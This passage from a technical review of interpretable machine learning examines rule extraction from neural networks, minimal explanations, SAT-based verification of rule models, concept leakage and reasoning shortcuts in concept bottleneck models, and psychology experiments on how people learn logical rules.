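| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |

Wang and colleagues use this example to justify giving RRL both AND and OR nodes in every layer, since a model limited to DNF could hardly learn such a formula. They also measure the model's size by the number of connections in the network, because several rules can share a node. That is a fair measure, but even a model with few connections could produce a very long text when its rules are written out as separate conjunctions.

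Other read-outs have the same growth problem. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) turns a small network into weighted logic trees, but the network needs one input for every combination of attributes. The five bird components would need 32 inputs, and 20 components would need more than a million.

### Rules extracted from an ordinary network

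RRL's rules are the model. Another approach is to train an ordinary network first and then look for rules that imitate it. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, do this with the neurons of a chosen layer:

1. For each neuron and class, find the activation threshold that best separates the class from the rest. The score for a threshold is the share of the class's inputs that reach it plus the share of other inputs that stay below it, so a perfect neuron gets 2.
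2. Keep the highest-scoring neurons for each class. Each becomes a true-or-false predicate.
3. Record which predicates are true for each training input of the class. Every distinct pattern becomes a conjunction, and joining the conjunctions with OR gives a DNF.
4. Train a decision tree to shorten the result.
5. Work out what each predicate responds to in the input.

The team compared NeuroLogic with two earlier extraction methods, ECLAIRE and CGXplain, on small networks. They used four data sets: an artificial one (XOR), two on breast cancer, and one on telescope images of particle showers.

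| Data set | Fidelity of ECLAIRE | Fidelity of CGXplain | Fidelity of NeuroLogic | Rules in NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4% | 92.4% | 90.3% | 10.8 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 94.7% | 94.7% | 92.7% | 5.8 |
| Breast cancer, tumor type | 89.4% | 89.1% | 92.0% | 3.6 |
| Telescope | 87.4% | 91.5% | 90.8% | 6.0 |

NeuroLogic had the highest fidelity on only one of the four, but it was much faster, taking 1 to 17 seconds where CGXplain took 9 to 463. Its rules on XOR were longer than necessary. The correct XOR label depends only on whether exactly one of two numbers rounds to 1, so four conjunctions of two literals are enough to describe both classes completely.

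Geng and colleagues also report that NeuroLogic's rules are far shorter, with an average of 2.7 literals per rule for tumor type against 27.8 for CGXplain. However, the figures for the older methods look like totals for the whole rule set. For ECLAIRE on the telescope data, the paper gives an "average" of 1,513 literals per rule, but a rule there needs at most 20, a lower and an upper limit for each of the ten features. If these are totals, CGXplain's average for tumor type is about 5.3, and its rules on the telescope data are shorter than NeuroLogic's, at 1.6 literals against 3.6.

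The larger test used DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, trained to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Rules over neurons in its last layer were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the network. These similar accuracies are weak evidence of fidelity, because the rules and the network could agree on as few as 61% of tweets if they made their mistakes on different ones.

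The choice of layer also matters. Rules from the first layer were only 38.92% accurate, so most of the processing that recognizes the emotion happens between the first layer and the last. The last-layer rules start from the output of that processing. To find out what their predicates respond to, the team masked words in the tweets and checked which predicates switched off. For sadness, this turned up words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". A classifier based on these words is the version people can read, and its F1 score for sadness was a modest 0.499, though still higher than the 0.297 of an existing emotion dictionary.

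Extraction can also involve several steps with different guarantees. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie train a decision tree to imitate a network and then convert the tree's paths into rules. The conversion is exact, but the tree only approximates the network. On a breast cancer data set, the network was 94% accurate and the 14 extracted rules were 89% accurate. They then tried removing each rule, each pair and each triplet, 469 combinations in all. Removing one triplet raised the rules' accuracy to 92%.

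Unlike deleting redundant rules, removing the triplet changed some predictions. The shorter list may be a better classifier but a worse description of the original network. Part of the improvement may also be luck, because it was the best result from many trials.

### Literals that a prediction doesn't need

Even when the model itself consists of rules, the rule that fires can explain the prediction poorly. A reader who sees "striped wing AND NOT hooked bill AND yellow bill AND NOT red crown" will assume that all four conditions mattered, though some may not have.

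A set of an input's component values is a reason for the prediction if every possible input with those values gets the same prediction. The reason is minimal if dropping any value from it would allow a different prediction. The research literature calls a minimal reason an abductive explanation.

The four literals above are photograph 1's path through the decision tree version of the toy classifier. "NOT hooked bill" is unnecessary, because a bird with a hooked bill and a striped wing is also species A.

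The path for photograph 2, "striped wing AND NOT hooked bill AND yellow bill AND red crown", has even more surplus literals. Its prediction is "not A". To find a minimal reason, a program can try to drop the literals one at a time, keeping a literal only if dropping it would make a path to species A possible. The tree has two paths to species A, one through "hooked bill" and one through "NOT hooked bill" and "NOT red crown".

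- Drop "striped wing". The remaining literals still block both paths, so it can go.
- Drop "yellow bill". "NOT hooked bill" and "red crown" still block both paths, so it can go too.
- Drop "NOT hooked bill". The first path opens, so this literal stays.
- Drop "red crown". The second path opens, so this literal stays.

A path through a decision tree can include literals that aren't needed to explain the prediction. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that the number of unnecessary literals can be arbitrarily large, even in the smallest tree that computes the same function. For example, any one of eight marks might be enough to identify a bird species. A tree has to test the marks one after another, so a bird with only the last mark follows a path of eight literals, seven of which are for absent marks. The minimal reason for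 the classification is the one mark that is present.

For trees, Izza and colleagues remedy this with algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree, and in their experiments the time was negligible. ProtoTree's average path of 8.3 tests is therefore an upper limit on the number of tests a reader needs to see, on average.

Decision lists are harder. A decision list tries its rules in order, and the first one that fires determines the label. Suppose the first rule is "red crown implies species B" and the second is "striped wing implies species A". Photograph 1 gets its label from the second rule, but "striped wing" isn't a reason by itself, because the first rule would label a bird with both a striped wing and a red crown as species B.

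In a longer list, an earlier rule for another species does not change the result if a still earlier rule for the right species always fires first. Even checking a proposed reason can therefore require searching many combinations. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev showed in 2023 that finding a minimal reason for a decision list is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) extends the analysis to decision sets, whose rules have no order. The main danger is negative overlap, where two rules for different classes can fire on the same input. Suppose the bird classifier also had the rule "yellow bill AND red crown implies species B". This rule can't fire with Rule 1, which forbids a red crown, but it and Rule 2 both fire on photograph 3. The classifier then needs another way to choose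 between the two species, and Rule 2 is no longer a sufficient reason for species A.

If a rule has no negative overlap, its literals are a reason whenever it fires. They are a minimal reason if, in addition, no rule in the set contains a redundant literal. (This second result also needs the default answer to be a different class, as it is in the toy classifier.) A literal can be redundant in two ways:

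- It follows from the rule's other literals. In "hooked bill AND bill visible AND striped wing", the hooked bill already implies that the bill is visible.
- Dropping it adds only inputs that other rules for the same class already cover. "NOT hooked bill" in photograph 1's path is an example, because Rule 2 covers the birds it excludes.

Rules 1 and 2 pass both tests, so either one is a minimal reason when it fires. The toy classifier has no rule for "not A", so a reason for that answer has to be computed. In photograph 4, the plain wing alone is a sufficient reason for "not A".

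Siala and colleagues then tested models from widely used software. All 175 scikit-learn classification trees whose analysis finished within an hour contained literals of the second kind, which made up 33% of all literals on average. Trees from a program that searches for optimal trees did better, but 135 out of 177 still contained such literals, with an average of 10%. About half of all pairs of rules with different classes could fire together in decision sets from the Orange toolkit, compared with 99% in sets from Boomer. Boomer deliberately combines the votes of many rules, which helps its accuracy but makes a single fired rule nearly useless as a reason for a prediction.

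Researchers have also computed logical explanations for entire neural networks. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) defines such an explanation as a formula over the input features that guarantees the predicted class wherever the formula holds. A solver starts from one input and widens the formula while the guarantee still holds. This is difficult because a typical neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero, so each neuron can double the number of cases to consider.

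The new method fixes some neurons in the state they have for the starting input and suggests a likely state for others. This allows it to handle deep networks that earlier logic-based methods couldn't, but the formula may cover a smaller region of inputs. Kolárik and colleagues also acknowledge that their explanations remain large and complex, so people need further tools to visualize them. A rule layer over a few dozen true-or-false components is a far easier case.

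### How a solver checks the rules

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula and either finds true-or-false values that make it true or proves that none exist. To prove a property, a builder uses the solver to search for a violation. If there is none, the property holds for every combination of components, including combinations that never occurred in training.

The same method works for Siala and colleagues' checks for dead rules, overlap and redundancy. In the table, K stands for everything the builder knows about the components, such as "yellow bill implies bill visible".

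| Question | Formula for the solver | Meaning of "no solution" |
|---|---|---|
| Can this rule ever fire? | K AND the rule's conditions | the rule is dead |
| Can two rules fire together? | K AND the conditions of both | they don't overlap |
| Does this rule add anything? | K AND its conditions AND no other rule for the class fires | the rule is redundant |
| Does the rule need this literal? | K AND its conditions with the literal reversed AND no other rule for the class fires | the literal is redundant |
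| Does the default answer ever apply? | K AND no rule fires | some rule always fires |

Finding the redundant rules generally took seconds. Finding the redundant literals took longer, about 94 seconds on average for the scikit-learn classification trees, because the program has to check every literal in every rule.

### Two properties of the bird classifier

Suppose an expert says that species A never has a red crown. To check whether the model follows this rule, the builder asks the solver for a case where the model predicts A and "red crown" is true.

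1. The prediction is A, so Rule 1 or Rule 2 must fire.
2. The crown is red, so Rule 1 can't fire.
3. Rule 2 must therefore fire, which requires a hooked bill and a striped wing.
4. A hooked bill implies that the bill is visible.

These conditions don't contradict each other, so the solver returns a counterexample, a bird with a hooked, visible bill of any color, a striped wing and a red crown. Photograph 3 shows one such bird. The property is false, and the builder can either add "NOT red crown" to Rule 2 or go back to the expert.

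The second property is that the model never predicts species A when the bill is hidden. This is also false on the rules alone. Neither rule includes "bill visible", so Rule 1 fires for a yellow bill, a striped wing, no red crown and no visible bill. Five of the 32 combinations of components violate the property.

All five also violate a component implication. If the model enforces both implications, the search ends differently:

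1. The bill is not visible, so the bill can't be yellow, because a yellow bill implies a visible one.
2. For the same reason, it can't be hooked.
3. Without a yellow bill, Rule 1 can't fire.
4. Without a hooked bill, Rule 2 can't fire.
5. The prediction is A only if one of them fires, which is a contradiction.

The solver did not have to guess here, because each step followed from the previous ones. In harder cases it has to try a value, follow the consequences, and go back if they lead to a contradiction. Most solvers can also report which parts of the formula caused the contradiction, as Izza and colleagues note. In this proof those parts include both component implications but not "NOT red crown", so the builder knows that the result depends on the implications and would still hold if the crown condition changed.

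The proof holds only for a model that enforces the implications, for example with Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's maximum layer. An extra term in the training loss isn't enough, because the model can still violate the implications.

### Rules with weights

When a model adds up weighted rules, the solver also has to check whether other rules can outvote the one that fired.

In the earlier invented example, Rule 2, "hooked bill AND striped wing", is worth 2.2 points for species A over species B, while "yellow bill AND red crown" is worth 2.7 points for B over A. The builder asks the solver for a case where Rule 2 fires and A doesn't win. The solver returns photograph 3, where both rules fire and B wins by 0.5. If the builder adds the condition that the crown isn't red, the rule for B can't fire and no such case exists. Therefore "hooked bill AND striped wing AND NOT red crown implies species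 A" always holds for this model, provided these are its only rules and species.

This kind of check needs a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles arithmetic as well as logic. A quick alternative is to add up everything that could count against the rule, but that can be too pessimistic. Suppose three other rules each subtract 0.9 points from Rule 2's lead of 2.2. The total is 2.7, so the quick test fails. But if one of them requires a red crown and another forbids it, at most two can fire at once, so they subtract at most 1.8 and the implication holds. Finding this out means checking which rules can fire together, and the number of possible groups can double with each additional rule.

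### Verifying Concept-based Memory Reasoner before deployment

Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), in which a neural network selects from a fixed rulebook, poses another problem. No one can write the selector as a short formula. Debot and colleagues avoid this by treating its choice as unknown. They give each rule a true-or-false variable meaning "the selector picks this rule" and require exactly one of these to be true. For a rulebook with Rules 1 and 2, the formula would be

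A = (pick 1 AND Rule 1 holds) OR (pick 2 AND Rule 2 holds).

A property that follows from this formula holds whichever rule the selector picks. Given the component implications, "never A with the bill hidden" still follows because both rules require a bill feature.

Debot and colleagues verified that the model that adds two handwritten digits never predicts a sum when the detectors output two different digits for the same image. For photographs of faces with 12 concepts, they tested the property that the model never predicts wavy hair for a bald person.

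They used a simple checker that goes through every combination of concepts the formula allows. With 12 concepts, there are only 4,096. They note that larger models would need proper verification tools, and that a reader could also confirm the digit property by reading the rules.

The face result depends on setting aside one of the rulebook's three rules for wavy hair. The other two require that the person isn't bald, but this one requires all 12 concepts at once, including "bald" and "blond hair". Debot and colleagues set it aside because nobody is both bald and blond. That is a reasonable assumption about people, but CMR's concept detectors work independently and can report both. If all 12 detectors fired and the selector picked this rule, the model would predict wavy hair for a person it had labeled bald.

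The experiment proves "bald implies NOT wavy hair" only for inputs where the detectors don't output both "bald" and "blond hair". A builder could prevent them from outputting both by putting the two concepts in an exclusive group, as in CREAM.

Some of CMR's rulebooks can't be used to prove any useful property of this kind. For restaurant reviews, both "negative" and "positive" have a rule without any conditions. The selector can pick either rule for any review, so the rulebook can't be used to prove a property of the form "never this label when the food is good". An expert can see this before deployment, but whether such a property holds depends entirely on the selector.

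### From the rules back to the photograph

If the builder proves a property of the exact rules but deploys the soft version, the deployed model can still violate that property, because a soft AND doesn't always agree with the exact one. RRL avoids this mismatch.

A property proved for extracted rules may not hold for the network they came from. At 92% fidelity, the network disagrees with the rules on 8% of the test inputs, and its output on any of those may violate the property. Even if the two agreed on every test input, the proof wouldn't cover the network's behavior on new inputs.

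The proofs about the bird classifier also start from the component values, not the photograph. With the maximum layer and a threshold of 0.3, both "yellow bill" and "bill visible" count as present in photograph 5, so the model predicts species A. The property "never A with the bill hidden" holds because "bill visible" counts as true, even though the bill is hidden in the photograph.

Extending the proof to the image would require defining a visible bill in terms of pixels, which no one has done. A method like Kolárik and colleagues' could prove that a detector gives the same answer for every image in some region around photograph 5, but not that any of those images shows a bill.

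## Testing whether the components mean what their names say

A proof about a component named "striped wing" applies to whatever that component computes, so a rule that looks correct can still mislead. The component may detect stripes but also encode other information in its exact score, which is called leakage. Or it may respond to something other than stripes while the classifier still predicts the right labels, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

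### Extra information in a score

Suppose every bird in a set of photographs has a yellow bill, and half the birds are species A and half are canaries. The true value of "yellow bill" is 1 for every photograph, so it can't distinguish the species. But if the detector outputs 0.99 for species A and 0.91 for canaries, a label predictor can separate them perfectly with a threshold of 0.95. The explanation would then be "yellow bill", even though both species have one.

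The usual definition of leakage relies on mutual information, I(U; V), the number of bits by which knowing U reduces the uncertainty about V. A component leaks information about the label when

I(score; label) > I(true value; label).

In the example, the true value provides 0 bits of information about the species, while the score provides 1 bit. A component can also leak information about other components.

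In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage can occur even when the detectors aren't trained on the labels. They trained two detectors, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze the detectors and trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Since both concepts were always false, its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

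A detector's score depends on how far an image lies from the detector's decision boundary. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the "is a 4" score also helps to tell other digits apart. In this experiment, the score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted with 86% accuracy whether a digit was odd or even.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes these differences. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that on artificial data with uninformative concepts, accuracy fell to about 50% with binary values, as it should. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the label information in the soft scores that the binary values lack. Concept Rule Learner prevents this kind of leakage by using binary components.

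Binary components can still carry information that their names don't describe. Each carries at most 1 bit, but identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8 bits, so 112 components have more than enough capacity. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no components captured a surprising amount of information about digit images. A detector trained together with the rules could also learn to report a yellow bill for every bird of species A, including those with black bills. Comparing the component with concept labels would at least reveal that error, but it wouldn't reveal a shift from 0.91 to 0.99 in a continuous component.

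### How little the bottleneck restricts

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which rewards a component for containing everything needed to predict its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing anything else. So a component could encode the entire photograph and still meet the objective.

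One experiment left some known factors out of the concept list and measured how much the components reduced uncertainty about them. On one set of object images, a standard bottleneck removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about a factor useful for the label, compared with 35.0% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck also removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about a factor irrelevant to the label.

Their remedy penalizes any information in a component beyond its concept. At the strongest setting, both figures fell to zero, and label accuracy dropped from 99.9% to 24.9%. Most of the original accuracy had therefore depended on information outside the concepts. The evidence for this is weaker on the bird dataset CUB, where the standard bottleneck and the ordinary network each removed only 3.8% of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes. The penalty lowered this to 2.4%, and species accuracy fell from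 77.6% to 73.5%.

Kalampalikis and colleagues use a simpler measure of leakage, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concept values. This measure can miss leakage if the model's other mistakes keep its accuracy below that best value.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, identify several causes of leakage: scores that can hold more information than the concepts, missing concepts, too little weight on concept labels, and a label predictor that can't express the true rule. The last cause also matters for rule layers. If the true rule needs an exclusive OR and the layer can't represent one, training will favor detectors that encode the missing part of the rule.

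### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a model with an incomplete concept list has to get the missing information from another source. With only 22 concepts on CUB, a bottleneck with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed channels identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as good.

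The second model also seemed to use the concepts sensibly. It was trained with an extra loss that penalized wrong labels when every concept was set to its true value. On average, 4.31 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those in the model with little leakage. Without the extra loss, the average was only 2.01.

This is a good argument for leakage when people want accurate predictions and the option to correct concepts. It doesn't apply to a builder who wants to prove properties of the rules, because a proof about the components doesn't establish anything about a label that also depends on 500 unnamed numbers. That builder is better off accepting the lower accuracy or adding the missing concepts.

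### Right labels from the wrong components

A reasoning shortcut can occur even when the rule is correct and fixed in advance. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) describes a car with the rule "pedestrian OR red light implies stop". If training rewards only correct stopping, the "red light" detector can learn to fire for pedestrians too, and the car still stops whenever it should. But if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when there is no pedestrian, it may drive toward a person it has classified as a red light.

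*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to models that also learn their rules. Its main example takes images of two handwritten digits and asks whether their sum is odd. The intended components are the digits. With the correct rule fixed, a detector can replace each odd digit with 1 and each even digit with 0. It turns 7 and 4 into 1 and 0, and both 7 + 4 and 1 + 0 are odd. For every pair of digits, the original and replaced sums are either both odd or both even, so the labels can't distinguish this detector from one that reads the digits.

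When the model also learns the rule, gaps in the training data allow more shortcuts. Suppose no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can then learn to subtract:

| Digits | Component values | First minus second | Is the sum odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| odd, odd | 1, 1 | 0 | no |
| odd, even | 1, 0 | 1 | yes |
| even, odd (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | yes |

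A model that outputs "odd" when the difference is 1 is right on every training pair and wrong on every pair left out of training. It is a joint reasoning shortcut because both its components and its rule differ from the intended ones.

### What counts as the intended meaning

A model may number its learned components differently from a person, or use 1 where the person would use 0. Neither difference matters if the rule accounts for it. For example, a component that fires for bills that are not yellow is harmless if the rule negates it. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the intended semantics if each component corresponds to exactly one true feature and if the rule gives the right label once someone has translated the components back into those features.

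Formally, let g be the list of true features and c the list of component values. The function α describes which component values the detectors produce for each g, β is the learned rule, and β* is the true one. The model has the intended semantics if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

where P reorders the features and ψ renames the values of each component separately without merging any. Substituting the first equation into the second gives β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g, including combinations that never occurred in training. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training data perfectly but doesn't have this form.

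### Counting the solutions for a missing kind of bird

Suppose the true rule is "yellow bill AND striped wing implies species A", and no training photograph shows a bird with a yellow bill and a plain wing. Every yellow-billed bird in training then has striped wings and belongs to species A, so "yellow bill implies species A" also fits the training data perfectly.

Assume that one component sees only the bill and the other only the wing. Each can be correct, reversed, always on or always off, which gives 16 pairs of detectors. A rule over two binary components is a truth table with four entries, so there are also 16 possible rules. Of the 256 combinations, 24 fit the training data:

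| Bill component | Wing component | How the rule behaves | Solutions | Prediction for a yellow bill and plain wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct or reversed | correct or reversed | requires both features | 4 | not A (right) |
| correct or reversed | correct or reversed | requires only the yellow bill | 4 | A (wrong) |
| correct or reversed | always on or always off | requires only the yellow bill | 16 | A (wrong) |

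The bill component has to carry information because some birds of species A differ from some birds outside it only in their bills. The wing component can mean anything. In one of the 16 solutions in the last row, the printed rule is exactly "yellow bill AND striped wing", but the "striped wing" component is always on, which a reader could not tell from the rule alone.

The other solutions in that row include duplicates. If "striped wing" is always on, the table's entries for "off" never matter, so several tables behave identically. Bortolotti and colleagues' counts also include such duplicates. For a small version of the odd-sum task, they count about 60 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 111,000 with a learned one, but the second number falls to 127 when they ignore unused table entries. On this stricter measure, learning the rule in their largest version raises the count from about 262,000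 to 4.2 million, which is still a large increase but much smaller than the increase in the unfiltered counts.

### When the intended solution is recoverable

In the bird example, the builder can rule out shortcuts in several ways:

| What the builder adds | Solutions that fit | Solutions with the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 24 | 4 |
| the true rule, fixed in advance | 2 | 1 |
| correct components, fixed by concept labels | 2 | 1 |
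| the true rule and correct components | 1 | 1 |
| labeled photographs of the missing kind of bird | 4 | 4 |

A model with only the true rule can still have a "striped wing" component that is always on, and a model with only correct components can still ignore the wing. Adding species labels for the missing birds removes all 20 shortcuts.

That last result depends on each detector seeing only its own part of the bird. If both detectors can see the whole bird, 384 solutions fit the original data, and only 8 have the intended meaning (8 instead of 4 because the two components can now swap roles). Adding the missing birds leaves 216 solutions, of which 208 are still shortcuts. In one of them, a single component detects "species A" directly and the rule repeats its output.

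Bortolotti and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A model that fits the training distribution as well as possible must have the intended semantics if all of these conditions hold:

- The input determines the true features without ambiguity.
- The true features determine the label.
- The rule layer never gains confidence in a label by hedging between two sets of component values that lead to different labels.
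- A count like the one above finds no shortcuts.

The bird classifier has trouble with the first two conditions. Photograph 5 hides the bill, so nobody can tell its color, and if leg color separates two species, the five components don't determine the label. The count is also hard to compute for larger models. Bortolotti and colleagues had to estimate it for their harder cases, even though those involved only a few digits.

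*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) provides an algorithm that checks whether a known set of rules determines the components uniquely. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, swapping the two components in "pedestrian OR red light" leaves the rule unchanged.

A few concept labels may be enough to break such a symmetry. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labeled image per digit to fix what each digit looks like. In the bird example, one labeled striped wing and one labeled plain wing would rule out a wing component that is reversed, always on, or always off, as long as the detector treats other wings the same way as the labeled ones. The model could still learn to ignore the wing.

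### Shortcuts in trained models

Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether training actually ends in shortcuts. The table shows F1 scores for models that received no concept labels. Before scoring, the team matched the learned components to the true ones as favorably as possible.

| Task | Model | Labels | Components | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
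| Sum of two digits | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Is the sum odd? | concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Is the sum odd? | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Is the sum odd? | DeepProbLog, with the true rule | 0.99 | 0.43 | given |
| Scenes of simple shapes | concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Scenes of simple shapes | DeepProbLog, with the true rule | 0.99 | 0.25 | given |

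The first task provably has no shortcuts if the model processes the digits separately, and these models learned the intended components and rules on that task. On the other tasks, models scored high on labels but learned poor components, even when the model had the true rule.

The team then trained a concept bottleneck without any pairs that had an even digit before an odd one. Its label score was 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.01 on the missing ones. Random guessing would have scored far higher, so the model had probably learned something like the subtraction shortcut. Training the rule on true digits and their labels left the score on missing combinations at 0.01. Full concept labels raised it to 0.40, and both together raised it to 0.97. Even with both, the learned rule scored only 0.69 when the team tested it separately on the missing combinations.

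Three popular remedies, used alone or together, did not improve the components or the rule beyond what concept labels achieved. The first requires the components to contain enough information to redraw the image. The second encourages the model to use all component values equally often. The third, contrastive learning, trains the model to give an image and an altered copy the same components. Contrastive learning did stop the model from merging different digits into one component, but a model can keep the digits apart and still assign them the wrong values.

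### What each test can detect

A builder can test the detectors, the rule or the whole model, and a shortcut may pass one test and fail another.

| Test | What it can reveal | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Compare components with concept labels on held-out photographs | a component that doesn't match its name | a wrong rule, or leakage in soft scores |
| Check the labels for unseen combinations of components | a wrong rule or component, but not which one | a shortcut that labels every combination correctly |
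| Change one component's value and compare the new label with an expert's | a rule that misuses the component, or leakage | a detector that responds to the wrong feature |

Held-out photographs are a weak test if they lack the same combinations of features as the training data. In the bird example, a "striped wing" detector whose input is the whole bird could respond to either stripes or a yellow bill. It would make no errors on the three kinds of bird in the collection, because every yellow-billed bird there has stripes. The test set therefore needs yellow-billed birds with plain wings. It also needs labels that describe each photograph, whereas CUB's labels describe each species.

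Concept accuracy can also miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, and both had perfect concept and label accuracy. When they replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model lost no label accuracy. The other scored 67 percentage points below a label predictor trained on true values, because it had relied on details of the scores.

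A builder can list the combinations of component values that never occur in training and test those where the learned rule and a simpler rule disagree. In this example, that combination is a yellow bill with a plain wing. Photographs of it expose all 20 shortcuts if each detector receives only its own part of the bird as input. If the detectors receive the whole bird, 208 shortcuts give the right label for every combination, so only concept labels can expose them.

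Setting a component's value directly does not test its detector, because it bypasses the detector. If "striped wing" is always on and the rule is correct, setting the component to 0 correctly changes the prediction to "not A". This happens even though the detector has never responded to a wing. Testing the detector requires changing the photograph, such as by painting over the stripes. VisionLogic's blurring test is a rough version of this.

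In ordinary bottlenecks, Parisini and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy after correcting concepts as proof of leakage, but they warn that a good result doesn't rule leakage out. A fall is harder to interpret when only a few concepts are corrected. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained models on CUB with 50 concepts and additional unnamed channels, then corrected the concepts one by one in random orders. They included Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss in training, so correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the sequences, predictions were at some point worse than before any correction, though usually not by much. Adding a penalty for harmful steps reduced this share to 51.4% and barely changed species accuracy.

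Verghese and colleagues suggest that partial corrections can create combinations absent from the label predictor's training data, even without leakage. For example, changing "yellow bill" from 0 to 1 while leaving "bill visible" at 0 produces a combination that no bird can have, so it makes sense to correct both before attributing a worse prediction to either component.

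## Testing whether people can read and use the rules

The checks so far compare a model with labels, formulas or other models. Whether its rules are readable depends on people, and on what they are trying to do. With the toy bird classifier, a reader might want to do any of the following:

- Simulate the model on a new input. Someone who looks only at Rule 1 would get photograph 3 wrong.
- Spot an error or a bias. For example, an expert might object that Rule 2 allows a red crown.
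- Describe the model's overall behavior. A good summary would mention that the model never predicts species A without a striped wing.

A person can do well on one task and badly on another. They can simulate a prediction of species A by finding one rule that fires, but they have to compare all the rules to summarize them. Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition of comprehensibility covers only simulation.

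The psychological experiments below test how people work rules out from examples, so they are only indirect evidence about how people read printed rules.

### How complexity affects learning

Feldman compared 41 types of rule in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). The 215 participants learned to recognize invented species of amoeba that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. For each species, they saw every possible amoeba at once, sorted into examples and non-examples. After 10 to 20 seconds the display disappeared, and they classified the amoebas one by one.

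Feldman measured a rule's Boolean complexity, which is the number of literals in the shortest equivalent formula. For example, "(yellow bill AND striped wing) OR (yellow bill AND NOT striped wing)" has four literals, but it means the same as "yellow bill", so its complexity is 1. The shortest formula for "both features or neither" has four literals. Accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled as the examples. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy, and Feldman attributes the rest to still-unknown strategies.

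The toy classifier's two rules have five literals between them, but an equivalent formula has four:

striped wing AND (hooked bill OR (yellow bill AND NOT red crown))

Its Boolean complexity is therefore 4, no matter how someone writes out the rules. This measure can help predict how hard the classifier's behavior is to learn from examples, but not which written version is easier to read.

Feldman's analysis also explains why people learn AND more easily than OR, a result that dominated earlier research. Of the four combinations of two yes-or-no features, AND is true of one, while OR and "implies" are each true of three. Each rule separates one combination from the other three, so all three rules are equally complex. Feldman suggests that AND is easier because it has fewer positive cases. If so, an implication should be about as hard to learn as an OR because both have three positive cases,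 not because of the word "if". Feldman bases this explanation on a reinterpretation of older studies, since his own experiments used three or four features.

### Learning AND and "implies" from examples

*The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) tested 108 concepts on 1,596 people, and seven of the concepts contained "implies". Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", an alien word that applied to some colored shapes. They saw 25 sets of one to five shapes, decided which shapes in each set were wudsy, and then saw the right answers. Earlier answers stayed on the screen, so participants had little to remember. Average accuracy was 78%.

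"Circle AND blue" was easier than every concept with "implies". But the concepts differ in how many objects they cover, which changes the score a guesser can expect. There were three shapes and three colors, so "circle AND blue" is true of one object in nine. Someone who randomly answers "yes" one time in nine would be right 80% of the time, because (1/9)² + (8/9)² = 0.80.

| Concept | Share of objects it covers | Expected score from guessing at that rate | Rank among the 108, from easiest |
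|---|---|---|---|
| circle AND blue | 1/9 | 80% | 15 |
| blue implies circle | 7/9 | 65% | 26 |
| circle implies blue | 7/9 | 65% | 31 |
| circle OR blue | 5/9 | 51% | 32 |

The ranking has the same order as the guessing scores, so it could arise even if people found all four concepts equally hard to understand. Piantadosi and colleagues warn against comparing raw accuracies for this reason.

The ranks are also noisy. "NOT blue implies circle" and "circle OR blue" cover exactly the same objects, and participants never saw either formula, yet the two rank 25th and 32nd. "Circle AND NOT blue" appears twice in the ranking, in 7th and 18th place. That 11-place gap is as large as the one between "circle AND blue" and "blue implies circle".

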